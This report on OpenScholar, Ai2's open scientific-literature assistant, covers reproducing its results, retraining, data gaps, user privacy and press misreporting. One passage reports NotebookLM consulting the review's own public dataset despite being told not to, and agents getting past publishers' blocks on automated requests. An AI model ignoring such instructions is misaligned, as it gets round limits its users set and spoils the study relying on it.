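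Ai2 can do so because it doesn't depend on selling subscriptions. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and his fortune has provided much of its money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed a combined $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. The Singaporean government also funded one of OpenScholar's senior researchers, according to the preprint, and Asai did part of the work in a mentorship programme with Meta.

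None of this guarantees that a particular demo will stay online. Donors and agencies pay for research, and an institute has little reason to maintain an old prototype once it has a better system, as Ai2 now does in Asta. Mushtaq Bilal, who works for a company with a competing literature-review tool, told *Nature* that OpenScholar could become one of the most popular apps for scientific searches if it were free to use. That popularity would increase Ai2's costs without bringing in income.

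If Ai2's money ran out, the demo would stop, and so might Semantic Scholar, which many self-hosted copies use to find recent papers. Ai2 would also stop updating the paper collection. A university with its own copy of OS-8B and the datastore could still answer questions from papers up to October 2024. A library that wants to rely on OpenScholar should download both now, even if it uses a hosted service for everyday questions.

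## Repeating the results and retraining the model

A university with its own copies of OS-8B and the datastore doesn't depend on Ai2's services, and others can check the work its researchers do with those copies. How much they can check depends on whether they want to get the same answer twice, repeat the published scores or retrain the model.

| Task | What it takes | Does the release supply it? |
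|---|---|---|
| Getting the same answer twice | The same weights, passages and settings | Yes, if the user saves the passages |
| Repeating the published scores | The datastore that ends in January 2023, the original search results and the original graders | Mostly for OS-8B, but no longer for OS-GPT4o |
| Rebuilding OS-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, the training examples, the scripts and the settings | Nearly, though a few settings are unclear |

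### Why two runs give different answers

OS-8B writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

The temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks each token. Close to zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, and higher values make other tokens more likely. Asai and colleagues set it to 0.7. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 64% and 36% at 0.7, so the model still picks the less likely one more than a third of the time. A typical OS-8B answer has about 800 tokens, so two runs almost never match word for word.

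These differences also affect the search, because the model writes both the keywords for Semantic Scholar and the feedback that triggers new searches. Two runs can therefore cite different papers, which matters much more than a change of wording.

Semantic Scholar and You.com keep adding papers, so OpenScholar's results vary over time whatever the settings. Citation counts also change, and a paper that gains citations can push another out of the final ten even if neither paper's text has changed.

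### How to get the same answer again

The most reliable way to repeat a result is to separate searching from writing, since the released code can write an answer from saved passages. A researcher runs the search once, saves the ten passages in order and uses that file for every later run. For the writing step, the researcher either sets the temperature to zero or keeps it at 0.7 and fixes the seed, the number that determines the random draws. Keeping it at 0.7 stays closer to the system that Asai and colleagues tested. Setting it to zero is simpler, but small models tend to repeat themselves more at zero.

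The feedback step can start new searches, so the researcher should either save the passages they return as well or turn feedback off. Turning it off hardly changed OS-8B's scores.

Small differences can remain even then. A graphics card may add numbers in a different order when handling several questions at once, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. If two tokens have almost the same score, that can change which one ranks first. Running one question at a time, on the same type of card and with the same software, avoids most of these differences.

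The version of each part matters too. Ai2's OpenSciLM page shows that the model was last updated in July 2025, and the retriever and reranker in November 2024. The model's update was probably just the licence correction, but a script that always downloads the latest files would pick up a real change without warning. Hugging Face gives every revision an identifier, which a script can use to request that exact revision.

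According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, Ai2 has released several versions of peS2o, the datastore's source, with different processing and cutoff dates, so the name alone does not identify the data precisely. The preprint gives the size of the finished datastore as 234 million passages in one place and 237 million in another, while Ai2's launch post gives about 250 million, so users should count the passages in their own index.

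A methods section, or a file published with it, should record the following.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording and any extra instructions |
| Date | The day of the search |
| Models | The revision of the writing model, retriever and reranker |
| Datastore | Version, number of passages and index format |
| Outside searches | Which services were on, and the keywords the model chose |
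| Passages | The text or identifiers of every passage, in order |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, number of passages and length limits (3,000 tokens for answers and 1,000 for feedback in the published tests) |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the code and of vLLM, the program that runs the model, and the type of graphics card |
| Output | The full answer, with drafts and feedback notes |

Identifiers are the safer choice for publication when a paper's licence does not allow others to share its text.

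*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (2026) describes emerging good practices for using language models in science. These include openness about prompts and the use of retrieved text, checking the output against authoritative sources, and reporting uncertainty. For OpenScholar, this could mean stating how many citations a person opened and how many of those supported the sentences that cited them.

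Fixing the seed makes an answer repeatable, even if the answer is wrong. For a literature review, it is often more useful to ask the question five times with different seeds and report which papers appear every time. At the published price, this would cost about 1.5 cents, and it would show readers how much the answer depends on chance.

### What users of commercial assistants cannot keep fixed

*Artificial intelligence's contribution to biomedical literature search* (2025) tested whether web browsing and specialist plug-ins make ChatGPT's searches more consistent. It divides such a search into the model, the data source and the user's input. A user of a commercial assistant can keep the input the same, but the company decides when to change the model and the data source.

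Companies do give some control over the model. OpenAI sells dated versions, called snapshots, through its API, and a researcher can keep using one until the company shuts it down. These dates for some models relevant to the OpenScholar comparison come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and a later version of it.

| Model | Snapshot date | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 26 June 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
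| GPT-4o, first version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, later versions | 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

The deep research model was available for about 13 months, while OpenScholar's paper took more than 14 months to get from preprint to journal. A study that relied on that model could have become impossible to repeat before a journal published it.

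OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. It gave only three months' notice for the later GPT-4o versions, and the list includes no reason. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in October that this was "without required notice". Another was looking for saved outputs from a GPT-3.5 version that OpenAI had already retired. Researchers who did not save their own outputs may have to do the same.

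The version behind a model's general name can also change. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on the same forum, a developer listed which snapshot each general name pointed to. By July 2026, a program that requested "gpt-4o" got the August 2024 version, not the May version that Asai and colleagues used. Someone trying to repeat the paper's results could therefore request "gpt-4o" and test a different version without noticing. Another developer in the thread wrote that the shutdowns would push them towards "Mistral, Chinese or OS stable models", where "OS" presumably means open source.

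Users of the ChatGPT website have even less control over the model, which OpenAI can change, as it did when it moved deep research to GPT-5.2. Even a dated snapshot keeps only the model fixed. The web changes every day, and users cannot download the search index as it was when they asked their question. They can save the report and the pages it cites, which lets others check the claims but not repeat the search.

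### Repeating the published scores

The first step is to use the right datastore, V2, which ends in January 2023. Asai and colleagues compared it with the newer V3 only by the publication years of the top 20 papers for each computer science question. With V3, many of these papers came from 2023 and 2024, even though the team had trained the retriever on the older collection. This helps anyone who wants current papers, but it doesn't show whether V3 would raise or lower the scores.

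The live searches contributed more to the published results than the emphasis on the datastore suggests. Any paper from after January 2023 in a tested answer must have come from Semantic Scholar, You.com or the model's memory. For example, OS-8B's answer about synthetic data twice listed MathGenie, a method whose paper came out in 2024.

A new run with live search would have access to two more years of papers. Experts wrote the marking lists for the computer science questions in July 2024 and the answers to the mixed questions in September 2024, and Asai and colleagues ask other researchers to ignore anything published later. Researchers would therefore need to filter both the live results and V3 by date, since V3 runs slightly past both dates. The search results the team saved online are a better starting point because they avoid this problem.

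The next step is grading, and here the scores differ a great deal.

| Score | Method | Can others still repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, computer science | An OpenAI model marks answers against the experts' lists | Probably only with a different grader |
| Correctness, yes-or-no and true-or-false questions | A script compares the answer with the label | Yes |
| Correctness, questions about single machine learning papers | A script measures word overlap with a reference answer | Yes |
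| Citation F1 | An open model checks each sentence against its source | Yes |
| Organisation, coverage and relevance | Open models from the Prometheus family give marks out of 5 | Yes, with corrected commands |
| Expert preferences | Sixteen scientists compare answers | Only with new experts, though the original judgements are public |

Asai and colleagues call the model that graded correctness "GPT4o-turbo", a name OpenAI has not used. They probably meant GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o to shut down on 23 October 2026. By mid-November neither was on its list of upcoming shutdowns, so the ordinary API should no longer offer them. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access to a retired model, but few researchers would be likely to do so just to repeat a benchmark. If the grader was a later version of GPT-4o, it will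 be available until 14 January 2027.

A different grader would probably give different scores. RAND, a US research organisation, compared five ways of using language models to mark answers against a set of criteria. It describes existing methods as biased, not very robust and often inconsistent with expert judgement, particularly in specialised science. Anyone who changes the grader should therefore mark every system again rather than compare new scores with old ones. The benchmark includes sample answers from four systems, which can be used to check whether two graders rank the systems in the same order.

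The preprint reports OS-8B's correctness as 51.1 in the main results and 51.3 in the test of individual steps, but its citation F1 is 47.9 in both. A fresh set of answers would almost certainly have changed the citation score too. The team may have graded the same answers twice, with variation in the grading changing the average by 0.2 points, or one figure may be a typing error. Either way, the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

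OS-8B's strongest result, its citation F1, is also one of the easiest to check because it relies on AttrScore, an openly available model that labels each source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The scoring script skips sentences under 50 characters because these are usually headings.

The Prometheus scores are repeatable, but the published instructions are wrong. In the benchmark's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms on launch day, the command for organisation and coverage uses a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus model, while the preprint describes a larger one called BGB. According to the README, BGB gives unstable scores for relevance, but the command for relevance uses it anyway. Someone who copied both commands would use the wrong grader for all three scores. The name of the file with the marking criteria is also spelled two ways, so the commands may not run until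 the user corrects it.

Reproducing the Prometheus scores would not show that they agree with human judgement. For OS-8B's answers, their correlation with human marks was 0.34 for organisation, 0.15 for coverage and −0.20 for relevance.

OS-GPT4o is the hardest version to reproduce because the model that wrote its answers is no longer available. Asai and colleagues warned in the preprint that changes to OpenAI's API could make exact reproduction difficult. Its scores and its wins over human experts can no longer be reproduced exactly. Other people can study the saved answers, but they cannot ask the same system a new question. The closest substitute is a later GPT-4o version, which is available only until mid-January.

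### The training recipe, step by step

OS-8B learned from answers that a larger model had produced with the same pipeline. Asai and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. They sampled 1 million abstracts from peS2o, looked up details such as year and citation count, and randomly picked 10,000 papers published after 2017.
2. Llama 3.1 70B read each abstract and wrote questions that might need several papers to answer.
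3. The same model answered the questions through the full OpenScholar pipeline. The team kept the first drafts and feedback notes as well as the final answers.
4. The model chose the better of the first and last versions, then graded it out of 5 for organisation and for accuracy. The team kept only answers with at least 4.5 on both.
5. They turned the results into three kinds of exercise: answering a question, criticising a draft, and revising a draft to follow one note.
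6. They added made-up fact-checking and yes-or-no questions based on highly cited papers, and SciRIFF, an existing set of exercises on scientific text. General instructions from Ai2's Tulu collection made up the other half of the data.
7. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 130,135 examples twice.

The training is unusual because it includes exercises in criticizing and revising answers. A small model trained only on finished answers is not trained to improve a bad one.

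The training recipe's main weakness is that one model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers. If it misread a passage, it could easily have approved its own mistake, and OS-8B would then have learned from it. The team did keep PubMedQA, SciFact and QASA, the three older datasets in the benchmark, out of the general and scientific training examples.

Retraining the model on the released examples should be affordable. SourcePulse's *OpenScholar by AkariAsai* lists eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards as the requirement. Two passes through the examples would take those cards roughly seven hours if the examples average 2,000 tokens, or about a day and a half at the team's upper limit of 10,000 tokens per example. Renting eight of the faster H100 cards for a full day would cost about $1,050 at Together AI's current price. Regenerating the 10,000 original answers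 would add about $100 at the preprint's price for OS-70B.

A few details are unclear, though:

- **Starting model.** The preprint names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, but Ai2's model card names the plain version. The preprint is probably right, since it repeats the name in its appendix.
- **Learning rate.** This setting controls how far each update changes the weights. Asai and colleagues give two values, 0.000005 and 0.0001, for "both models" without saying which models they mean. The lower value probably belongs to OS-8B.
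- **Batch size.** The team used one example at a time and combined two before each update. If that applies to each of eight cards, training took about 16,000 updates. If it is the total, it took about 130,000.
- **General data.** The preprint cites a 2023 version of Tulu, while the model card names Tulu 3. The team thanks a colleague for an early version of Tulu 3, so the final public release may not match what they used.

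The released scripts may settle the first three points, and using the released training file avoids the last one. A retrained model would still have different weights because the order of the examples and the rounding would differ, so the realistic goal is to match the scores.

The project's README gives only 13,000 training examples, while the preprint gives 130,135. The simplest explanation is that the README is missing a zero. The 13,000 could also be only the examples from the OpenScholar pipeline, since 10,000 questions and strict filtering might well produce that many. Leaving out the general-purpose half cannot explain the difference, because that would still leave about 65,000. The preprint's exact count leaves little doubt about how many examples the team trained on, and anyone who downloads the file can count the rows before renting any machines.

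Retraining the retriever is a large job, even though the model is small. The team continued training Contriever on peS2o, news articles and mathematical text for 500,000 steps of 4,096 examples, or about 2 billion examples. A new retriever would also make the existing index useless, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. Most groups should download the retriever and retrain only the writing model, if they retrain anything.

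### What other people have done with the release

No independent group seems to have published a full repeat of the main scores or a retrained OS-8B. Ai2's 2025 test does not confirm the original numbers, because it used a new benchmark and a different search service, and some of the same people worked on both projects.

Outsiders have mostly reused parts of OpenScholar. DeepScholar-Bench replaced the writing model, and Medea replaced the search. Medea's search tool returns abstracts, citation counts and publication details, so its OpenScholar step probably works mainly from abstracts and misses details that appear only in the body of a paper.

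Download figures also suggest that people mostly reuse parts of the system. The OpenSciLM page shows 529 recent downloads for OS-8B, 323 for the reranker and 135 for the retriever. Searching the released index with a new question requires the retriever, so most people who download OS-8B are probably giving it passages from somewhere else or just trying out the model.

There are few public bug reports. The most consequential was the complaint about the model's licence. A user of ScholarQA-CS2, the later benchmark, reported that an example in its paper was missing from the released data and asked which function to use for scoring existing answers. The main OpenScholar repository had four open issues a month after launch. In February 2026, the month the *Nature* paper came out, SourcePulse found that nobody had changed the code for five months or opened an issue in the previous 30 days. Stable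 code makes it easier to repeat old results, but a group that runs into a problem today will probably have to fix it without much help.

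## Finding out who can use it and which papers it reads

Few people have run OpenScholar on their own machines, but tens of thousands have used it through Ai2's website, which is free and needs no installation. Its datastore is built from English-language papers published since 1970, and it holds only the abstracts of most of them. Reading paywalled papers in full still requires a subscription, so for some topics a university library login makes more difference than the choice of assistant.

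### Many visitors, few installations

The demo's 30,000 users and OS-8B's 529 downloads were counted over different periods, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Times Higher Education's total for the demo built up over fourteen and a half months, at about 2,100 people and 6,200 questions a month. The download figure, from Ai2's Hugging Face page in early July, covers only the previous 30 days, as a user explains in the forum thread *Model download statistics*.

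Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files on its servers. Another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, adds that the count includes HEAD requests, which ask about a file without fetching it. A single server that checks for updates every morning could add 30 to the monthly figure. Downloads can also undercount users, since a university might download the model once and serve hundreds of researchers from that copy.

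The retriever's 135 downloads are a better indication of how many groups run the whole system themselves. Even if each download came from a different group, that is few compared with the number of people visiting the website.

People used Asta, Ai2's newer platform, far more than the demo. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released 258,935 queries that people sent to Asta's paper search and report writer between February and August 2025. That is roughly 43,000 a month, about seven times the demo's average, even though it includes only users who agreed to share their data.

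How many users came back is less clear. Haddad and colleagues write in one place that about 40% of users asked at least two questions, and in another that repeat users outnumbered one-time users two to one. These can't both be true of the same group. Their figures on errors are more useful. Only 10% of first-time users who hit an error returned, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt worked. If a tool took days to install, most of these people would probably give up before asking a question.

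Most researchers seem to want a website that works, so OpenScholar's openness has helped most users indirectly, by giving developers something to build on.

### Who gains most from a free tool

Researchers without journal subscriptions gain the most from OpenScholar, because when it cites the full text of an open-access paper, they can open the paper and check the claim. An assistant with access to licensed journals might give a better answer, but these readers couldn't check that answer against its sources. The advantage is partial, because many abstracts in OpenScholar's datastore may belong to paywalled papers.

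A free website also helps students and scientists who can't easily afford $20 a month. Self-hosting doesn't help them, because renting a server costs far more than a subscription.

Researchers in some countries cannot buy the main commercial tools. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in mainland China. A group there can run OS-8B on its own hardware, and if it cannot reach Hugging Face, Meta's licence allows a colleague elsewhere to pass on a copy. The group cannot use OS-GPT4o because it depends on OpenAI.

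Language is a harder barrier. When Soldaini and Lo built peS2o, the collection behind the datastore, they ran a language detector on every paragraph and kept a paper only if English was the most common result. An answer about public health in Brazil will therefore leave out anything Brazilian researchers published only in Portuguese. Llama 3.1 can write in several languages, so a user might get an answer in Portuguese, but it would still be based on English papers.

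The OpenScholar team trained the retriever on the same English collection, so it will probably find worse matches for a question in another language, and it is better to translate the question into English first. Some users apparently did, since one entry in Ai2's *Literature Synthesis Queries*, the published set of demo questions, is a stray request for "the correct Chinese text for translation".

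### Questions typed into the demo can become public

Ai2 records what people type into the demo and has released 50,000 of their questions in a public dataset, more than half of the total the demo had received by February 2026. Hajishirzi told the University of Washington that the team had looked through the demo's responses and noticed that colleagues were using the tool.

The dataset has no column for names, but the questions can reveal a lot. The longest is about 9,400 characters, or roughly 1,500 words. Six of the first 100 entries look like sentences from someone's draft, and one of these includes a request to rewrite it in academic form. Another user describes a new way to shorten a PET scan, a type of medical imaging, by estimating the missing middle of a measurement from its early and late parts. The user asks for help with the introduction to an article about it.

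Anyone may copy these entries under the CC BY licence, so Ai2 could not withdraw every copy if a user objected. A published question could also complicate a patent application, because an invention generally has to be new when the applicant files.

Ai2's description of the demo dataset mentions neither consent nor the removal of personal details. Visitors must accept Ai2's *Privacy Notice* to use the free demo site, and Ai2's *Terms of Use* govern what they submit, though most visitors probably don't read either document.

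Asta handles user data better. According to Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), its dataset includes questions only from people who chose to share them, and a language model flagged less than 1% of queries for removal because they might contain personal information. But a filter for personal information doesn't remove research ideas. One published question, which ends with "Discuss my results", asks why certain altered bacterial strains trigger a stronger immune response than the normal strain.

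Pasting in unpublished work seems to help users, but the more they supply, the more could leak. In Asta's report writer, the odds that a user clicked through to a paper were 47% higher when the question included a long description or part of a draft. Questions to the report writer averaged 37 words, compared with five on Semantic Scholar.

For an unpublished idea, the safest choice is a self-hosted OS-8B with all outside searches turned off. Even the keywords sent to Semantic Scholar can reveal something about the idea, and Ai2 keeps records of searches there too. Haddad and colleagues compared queries from 2022 with queries from 2025.

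A commercial assistant can still be more private than the free demo. Many companies promise business and university customers not to train models on their questions, and they have little reason to publish those questions. But the user has to rely on the contract, whereas a computer with no outside connection cannot send the questions anywhere.

### What the datastore leaves out

OpenScholar's datastore covers 45 million papers, which is only part of the scientific literature, and it probably has only the abstracts for most of them. S2ORC, the datastore's parent collection, had the full text of only 8.1 million of its 81.1 million English-language papers when Ai2 introduced it in 2020.

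Some of the losses come from cleaning. Soldaini and Lo prepared the collection for training language models, which requires clean text more than complete coverage. Between the first and second versions, they added a filter for scanning errors such as stray spaces inside words, and the number of abstracts fell from 59 million to 31 million. That loss matters little for training, but a search tool may no longer be able to find the papers whose abstracts were removed.

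OpenScholar's datastore also leaves out figures, tables and reference lists from the full texts. Papers in medicine and machine learning often report their main results in tables. If a drug dose or test score appears only in a table, the datastore doesn't contain it, even when the paper is open access.

Papers from before 1970 are missing because the scans contained too many errors. The loss is minor for machine learning but serious for mathematics, history and other fields that still rely on older work.

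Paywalls affect some fields more than others, but Asai does not say where they weaken OpenScholar's answers most. Soldaini and Lo list history, philosophy and sociology among the collection's subjects but don't say how many papers each has. A librarian can estimate the numbers by taking a random sample of records and looking up their identifiers in Semantic Scholar, which lists each paper's field. A quicker test is to search the datastore for 50 papers that a department's researchers consider essential.

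Even where the papers are available, ScholarQABench scores are little guide to how well OpenScholar answers questions in the social sciences or humanities, because the benchmark has no questions from those fields. People ask OpenScholar social science questions anyway. Of the first 100 questions in the demo dataset, 36 are about computer science and 18 about medicine, but 14 are about psychology, business, education or other social sciences. Those 14 include questions on narcissism scales, government debt and whether a café's atmosphere affects customer satisfaction.

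### What a library login adds

The clearest evidence on access comes from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026). The study started from a published review, led by Schultz, of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Of the 102 articles that review identified as containing the term, four were specifically about the plume, 14 used it as an important part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it in passing.

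In July and August 2026, the team gave five assistants the same prompt and counted how many of the 102 articles each one named. Two of the five, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its web browser. The team then ran both agents twice, first with the browser's cookies cleared and then after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

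| Assistant | Model | Articles found | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's Research mode | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | – |

Without the library login, the five assistants together found 57 articles. Gemini may have found more than 16, since it reported 35 but named only some of them. The sixth tool in the study, Google's NotebookLM, answers from documents that the user uploads. The team did not score its search because NotebookLM used the review's own public dataset despite being told not to.

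The login got the agents past blocks on automated requests as well as paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before logging in. The site did not block Codex, which found eight. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from subscriptions and how much from getting past such blocks. They also ran each tool only once per task, so chance may explain some of the differences, though it is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 79.

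The extra articles came through the university's subscriptions, not through any special access that OpenAI or Anthropic had bought. A researcher without a library login would have gotten the lower numbers, even with a paid plan. An open agent that could control a browser might gain just as much from the same login.

OpenScholar was not in the test, but the plume articles show what kinds of papers it could miss. The paper that first described the mechanism appeared in 1968, so the datastore's date filter would exclude it, unless the newest version relaxed that rule. The live search on Semantic Scholar might still find its abstract. Passing mentions would be harder to find because, for most of its papers, OpenScholar can't search the full text, and neither can Web of Science. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar,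 which searches full text, returned 183.

A stored collection has one advantage over an agent on the live web. Ai2 only has to obtain a paper's text once, and after that publishers' websites can't block the user's software from reading the copy in the datastore.

### What the tools wrote with every paper in hand

Access solved the problem of finding articles, but AI tools still misread some of them. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles as PDFs and asked them to record how each one used the term. All three recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth. But Codex also put 79% of the passing mentions in that group, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A reader who relied on these labels would greatly overestimate how much scientists had studied the plume.

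The same tools then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including where the air comes from and what remains unknown. Two experts scored each theme from 1 to 5 for writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness, without knowing which tool had written what. They were Schultz and a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review.

| Tool | Words | Articles cited | Schultz's average | Other expert's average |
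|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 4.32 | 2.82 |

The two experts disagreed about which tool was best, and they are too few to settle the question. Both scored every synthesis lower for insight than for accuracy, making insight the main weakness. The second expert gave the three tools between 3.6 and 3.8 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it had strict rules against unsupported statements and did little to encourage interpretation.

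Only a specialist would have caught some of the errors. All three tools overstated how much scientists agreed, despite a warning in the prompt. NotebookLM got both of its direct quotations wrong. It attributed one to a published article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

The 1968 paper originally defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles get this wrong, and the tool repeated their mistake in one synthesis, describing the plume as warm, moist air. OpenScholar could easily do the same, especially if it could not read that 1968 paper.

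### Publishers' deals and a library's own papers

Publishers have begun to sell AI companies access to their journals and books. In 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft worth more than $10 million in its first year. In 2025 Wiley announced a partnership with Anthropic to connect its journals to Claude.

Such deals can cover the right to train a model on the text or the right to search it. A model trained on an article may still be unable to cite it reliably, as the tests of models working from memory show. If the company can search the text, its assistant can find the relevant passage and quote it, so only search rights give a research assistant a clear advantage over OpenScholar. In some fields one deal could matter a lot. For example, Wiley's platform held 62 of the 102 plume articles.

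This would be hard for an open project to match. Ai2 could license articles for its own website, but a publisher probably wouldn't let it include them in a datastore that anyone can download. The downloadable version would therefore differ more from Ai2's hosted tools as they gained access to more paywalled text.

A university can partly close the gap by adding papers from its own library. For a small collection, this does not require a new index:

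1. Download the articles and extract their text. Older scans may need text recognition first.
2. Cut the text into titled 250-word passages, as the OpenScholar team did.
3. Have the reranker score every passage against the question.
4. Give the ten best passages to OS-8B.

At 20 passages per paper, the 102 plume articles would yield about 2,000 passages, which the reranker could score directly. A larger collection would need its own index, built with the OpenScholar retriever, which the system could then search alongside the main datastore.

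The library should check its contracts with publishers before anyone starts. Some contracts restrict automated downloading or the use of articles with AI tools, and a publisher that detects bulk downloads may suspend access for the whole campus. Running OS-8B locally keeps the text on the university's machines, which may make permission easier to get, but the library would still need it.

Adding papers doesn't change the limit of ten passages per draft. So someone reviewing all 102 plume articles would have to ask many narrow questions, or run the model on one article at a time and combine the results.

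## Checking press reports against the paper

In the *Nature* paper, experts liked the open version of OpenScholar's answers about as much as answers that scientists had written in an hour. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The GPT-4o that OpenScholar beat had no search tool. Some outlets made these distinctions clear, but others didn't, and someone who learned about OpenScholar from the news in February 2026 could easily have thought that a free, open chatbot had beaten ChatGPT and that experts preferred it to PhD students 70% of the time. One of the mistakes probably began in a press release.

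### Which outlets led with openness, price or a contest

The US journal *Science* headlined its story "Open-source AI program can answer science questions better than humans" and, in the line below, described OpenScholar as "developed by and for academics". *Nature*'s own news story led with OpenScholar beating "giant LLMs" (large language models), rather than humans, and with its accurate citations. Price quotes *Nature*'s headline without the words "open-source", but a copy on the investor website AllMind, *Open-source AI tool beats giant LLMs in literature reviews*, begins with them. The editors may have changed the headline after publication.

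In Britain, *Times Higher Education* led with the claim that the chatbot "outperforms PhDs". It gave price more prominence than the other outlets, with the phrase "cheap research round-ups" directly under the headline. *Nature* covered price further down in its story, with Hajishirzi's podcast remark about GPT-5.

The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) led with the claim that OpenScholar's citations are as accurate as human experts', and described the model as open source from the start. A Japanese environmental research institute listed the release under its own headline, which put the public launch first and citation accuracy second (NIES's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026)).

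Coverage in China also led with citations. In *引文幻觉大幅下降的AI模型诞生 准确率与人类专家相近*, 张 (2026) reported for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* on an AI model with far fewer invented citations and near-expert accuracy. The reporter, Zhang Mengran, closely followed *Nature*'s press release. An editor's comment at the end had more to do with openness. The editor compared GPT to an all-purpose fishing net that brings up plastic beads along with the pearls, and OpenScholar to a net made for science that all scientists can help improve.

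Two Indian outlets framed the story as a competition. Although Open Source For You is a magazine about open software, its article *OpenScholar Beats ChatGPT In Scientific Citation Accuracy* emphasized the comparison with ChatGPT over the system's openness. In March, the technology site Sify published *PhD Students, Pack Your Bags* (Bordoloi, 2026), which treated the system as a welcome rival to doctoral students.

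No established newspaper in continental Europe or Latin America seems to have reported on the paper in Spanish, Portuguese, French or German. Researchers who read mainly in those languages may have gained the most from a free tool, but they were less likely to hear about it.

### The 70% result needed a commercial model

The paper's abstract gives the two human-preference results separately. The outlets treated them very differently.

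| Source | How it reported the results |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the *Nature* paper | 51% for OS-8B, 70% for OS-GPT4o |
| University of Washington | 51% for OpenScholar, 70% for its methods combined with GPT-4o |
| Times Higher Education | 51% for OpenScholar, 70% for "ScholarQABench" |
| Nature Asia, in English and Japanese | "around 50% to 70%" for OpenScholar |
| 张 | 50% to 70% for OpenScholar |
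| Bordoloi | "51% to 70%" for OpenScholar |
| Open Source For You | "more than 50 per cent" for OpenScholar, no mention of 70% |

Times Higher Education mistook the benchmark, ScholarQABench, for a version of OpenScholar. It called ScholarQABench a "spin-off version" and said experts preferred its responses 70% of the time. The abstract has almost the same sentence, but it names "OpenScholar-GPT-4o", so the reporter's substitution left out that the result involved OpenAI's model.

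At the end of the article, Times Higher Education correctly reported that the researchers were making both OpenScholar and ScholarQABench available. This made the earlier sentence more misleading, because a reader who believed it would wrongly conclude that the chatbot with the 70% result was free to download, when that result depended on GPT-4o.

The merged range is less obviously wrong but more common. "50% to 70%" combines two systems' scores, but it looks like the uncertainty around one system's score or a result that varied by subject. Nature Asia used the range in the press release, and 张 repeated it the same day. Bordoloi's more exact "51% to 70%" suggests that he had seen the abstract and merged the numbers himself. The Japanese release, Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), ends with a note advising readers to check the original paper for accurate details, and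 the paper lists the two versions separately.

张's report has another problem in the same sentence. The press release compares OpenScholar's answers with those of "expert annotators", the scientists who wrote answers for the study. The report uses the word 注释器, which normally refers to a tool or program that adds annotations, so some readers may have thought that OpenScholar had beaten another piece of software.

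Crediting OpenScholar as a whole with 70% reverses the evidence for someone choosing between open and commercial tools, because that result comes from an improved commercial model, not an open replacement. The abstract also reports that the OpenScholar pipeline raised GPT-4o's correctness by 12%. Times Higher Education, Nature Asia and 张 all left out this finding, which is probably the most useful one for people who already pay for a commercial model.

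The mistake could also lead to a bad purchase. A library that installs OS-8B because of the 70% figure would get the version that experts preferred 51% of the time. If it then switches to OS-GPT4o, each answer will cost about 17 times as much at the preprint's prices, and OpenAI will receive the questions. The GPT-4o version used in the study is also no longer generally available. No version has both the 70% result and the "less than a penny" price in the Times Higher Education article. The article's upper price, 3.5p, matches OS-GPT4o.

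### Trained on 45 million papers, or searching them

OS-8B is a further-trained Llama 3.1, and the 45 million papers are in the datastore that the system searches. Two press reports confuse the model with this datastore. Open Source For You reported that the model "was trained exclusively on 45 million open access scientific papers". Times Higher Education was vaguer and described OS-8B as "based on" the papers, in contrast to models trained on the entire internet.

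The mistake has a little truth in it, because the team trained the retriever on an earlier version of the same collection, but the retriever doesn't write any text.

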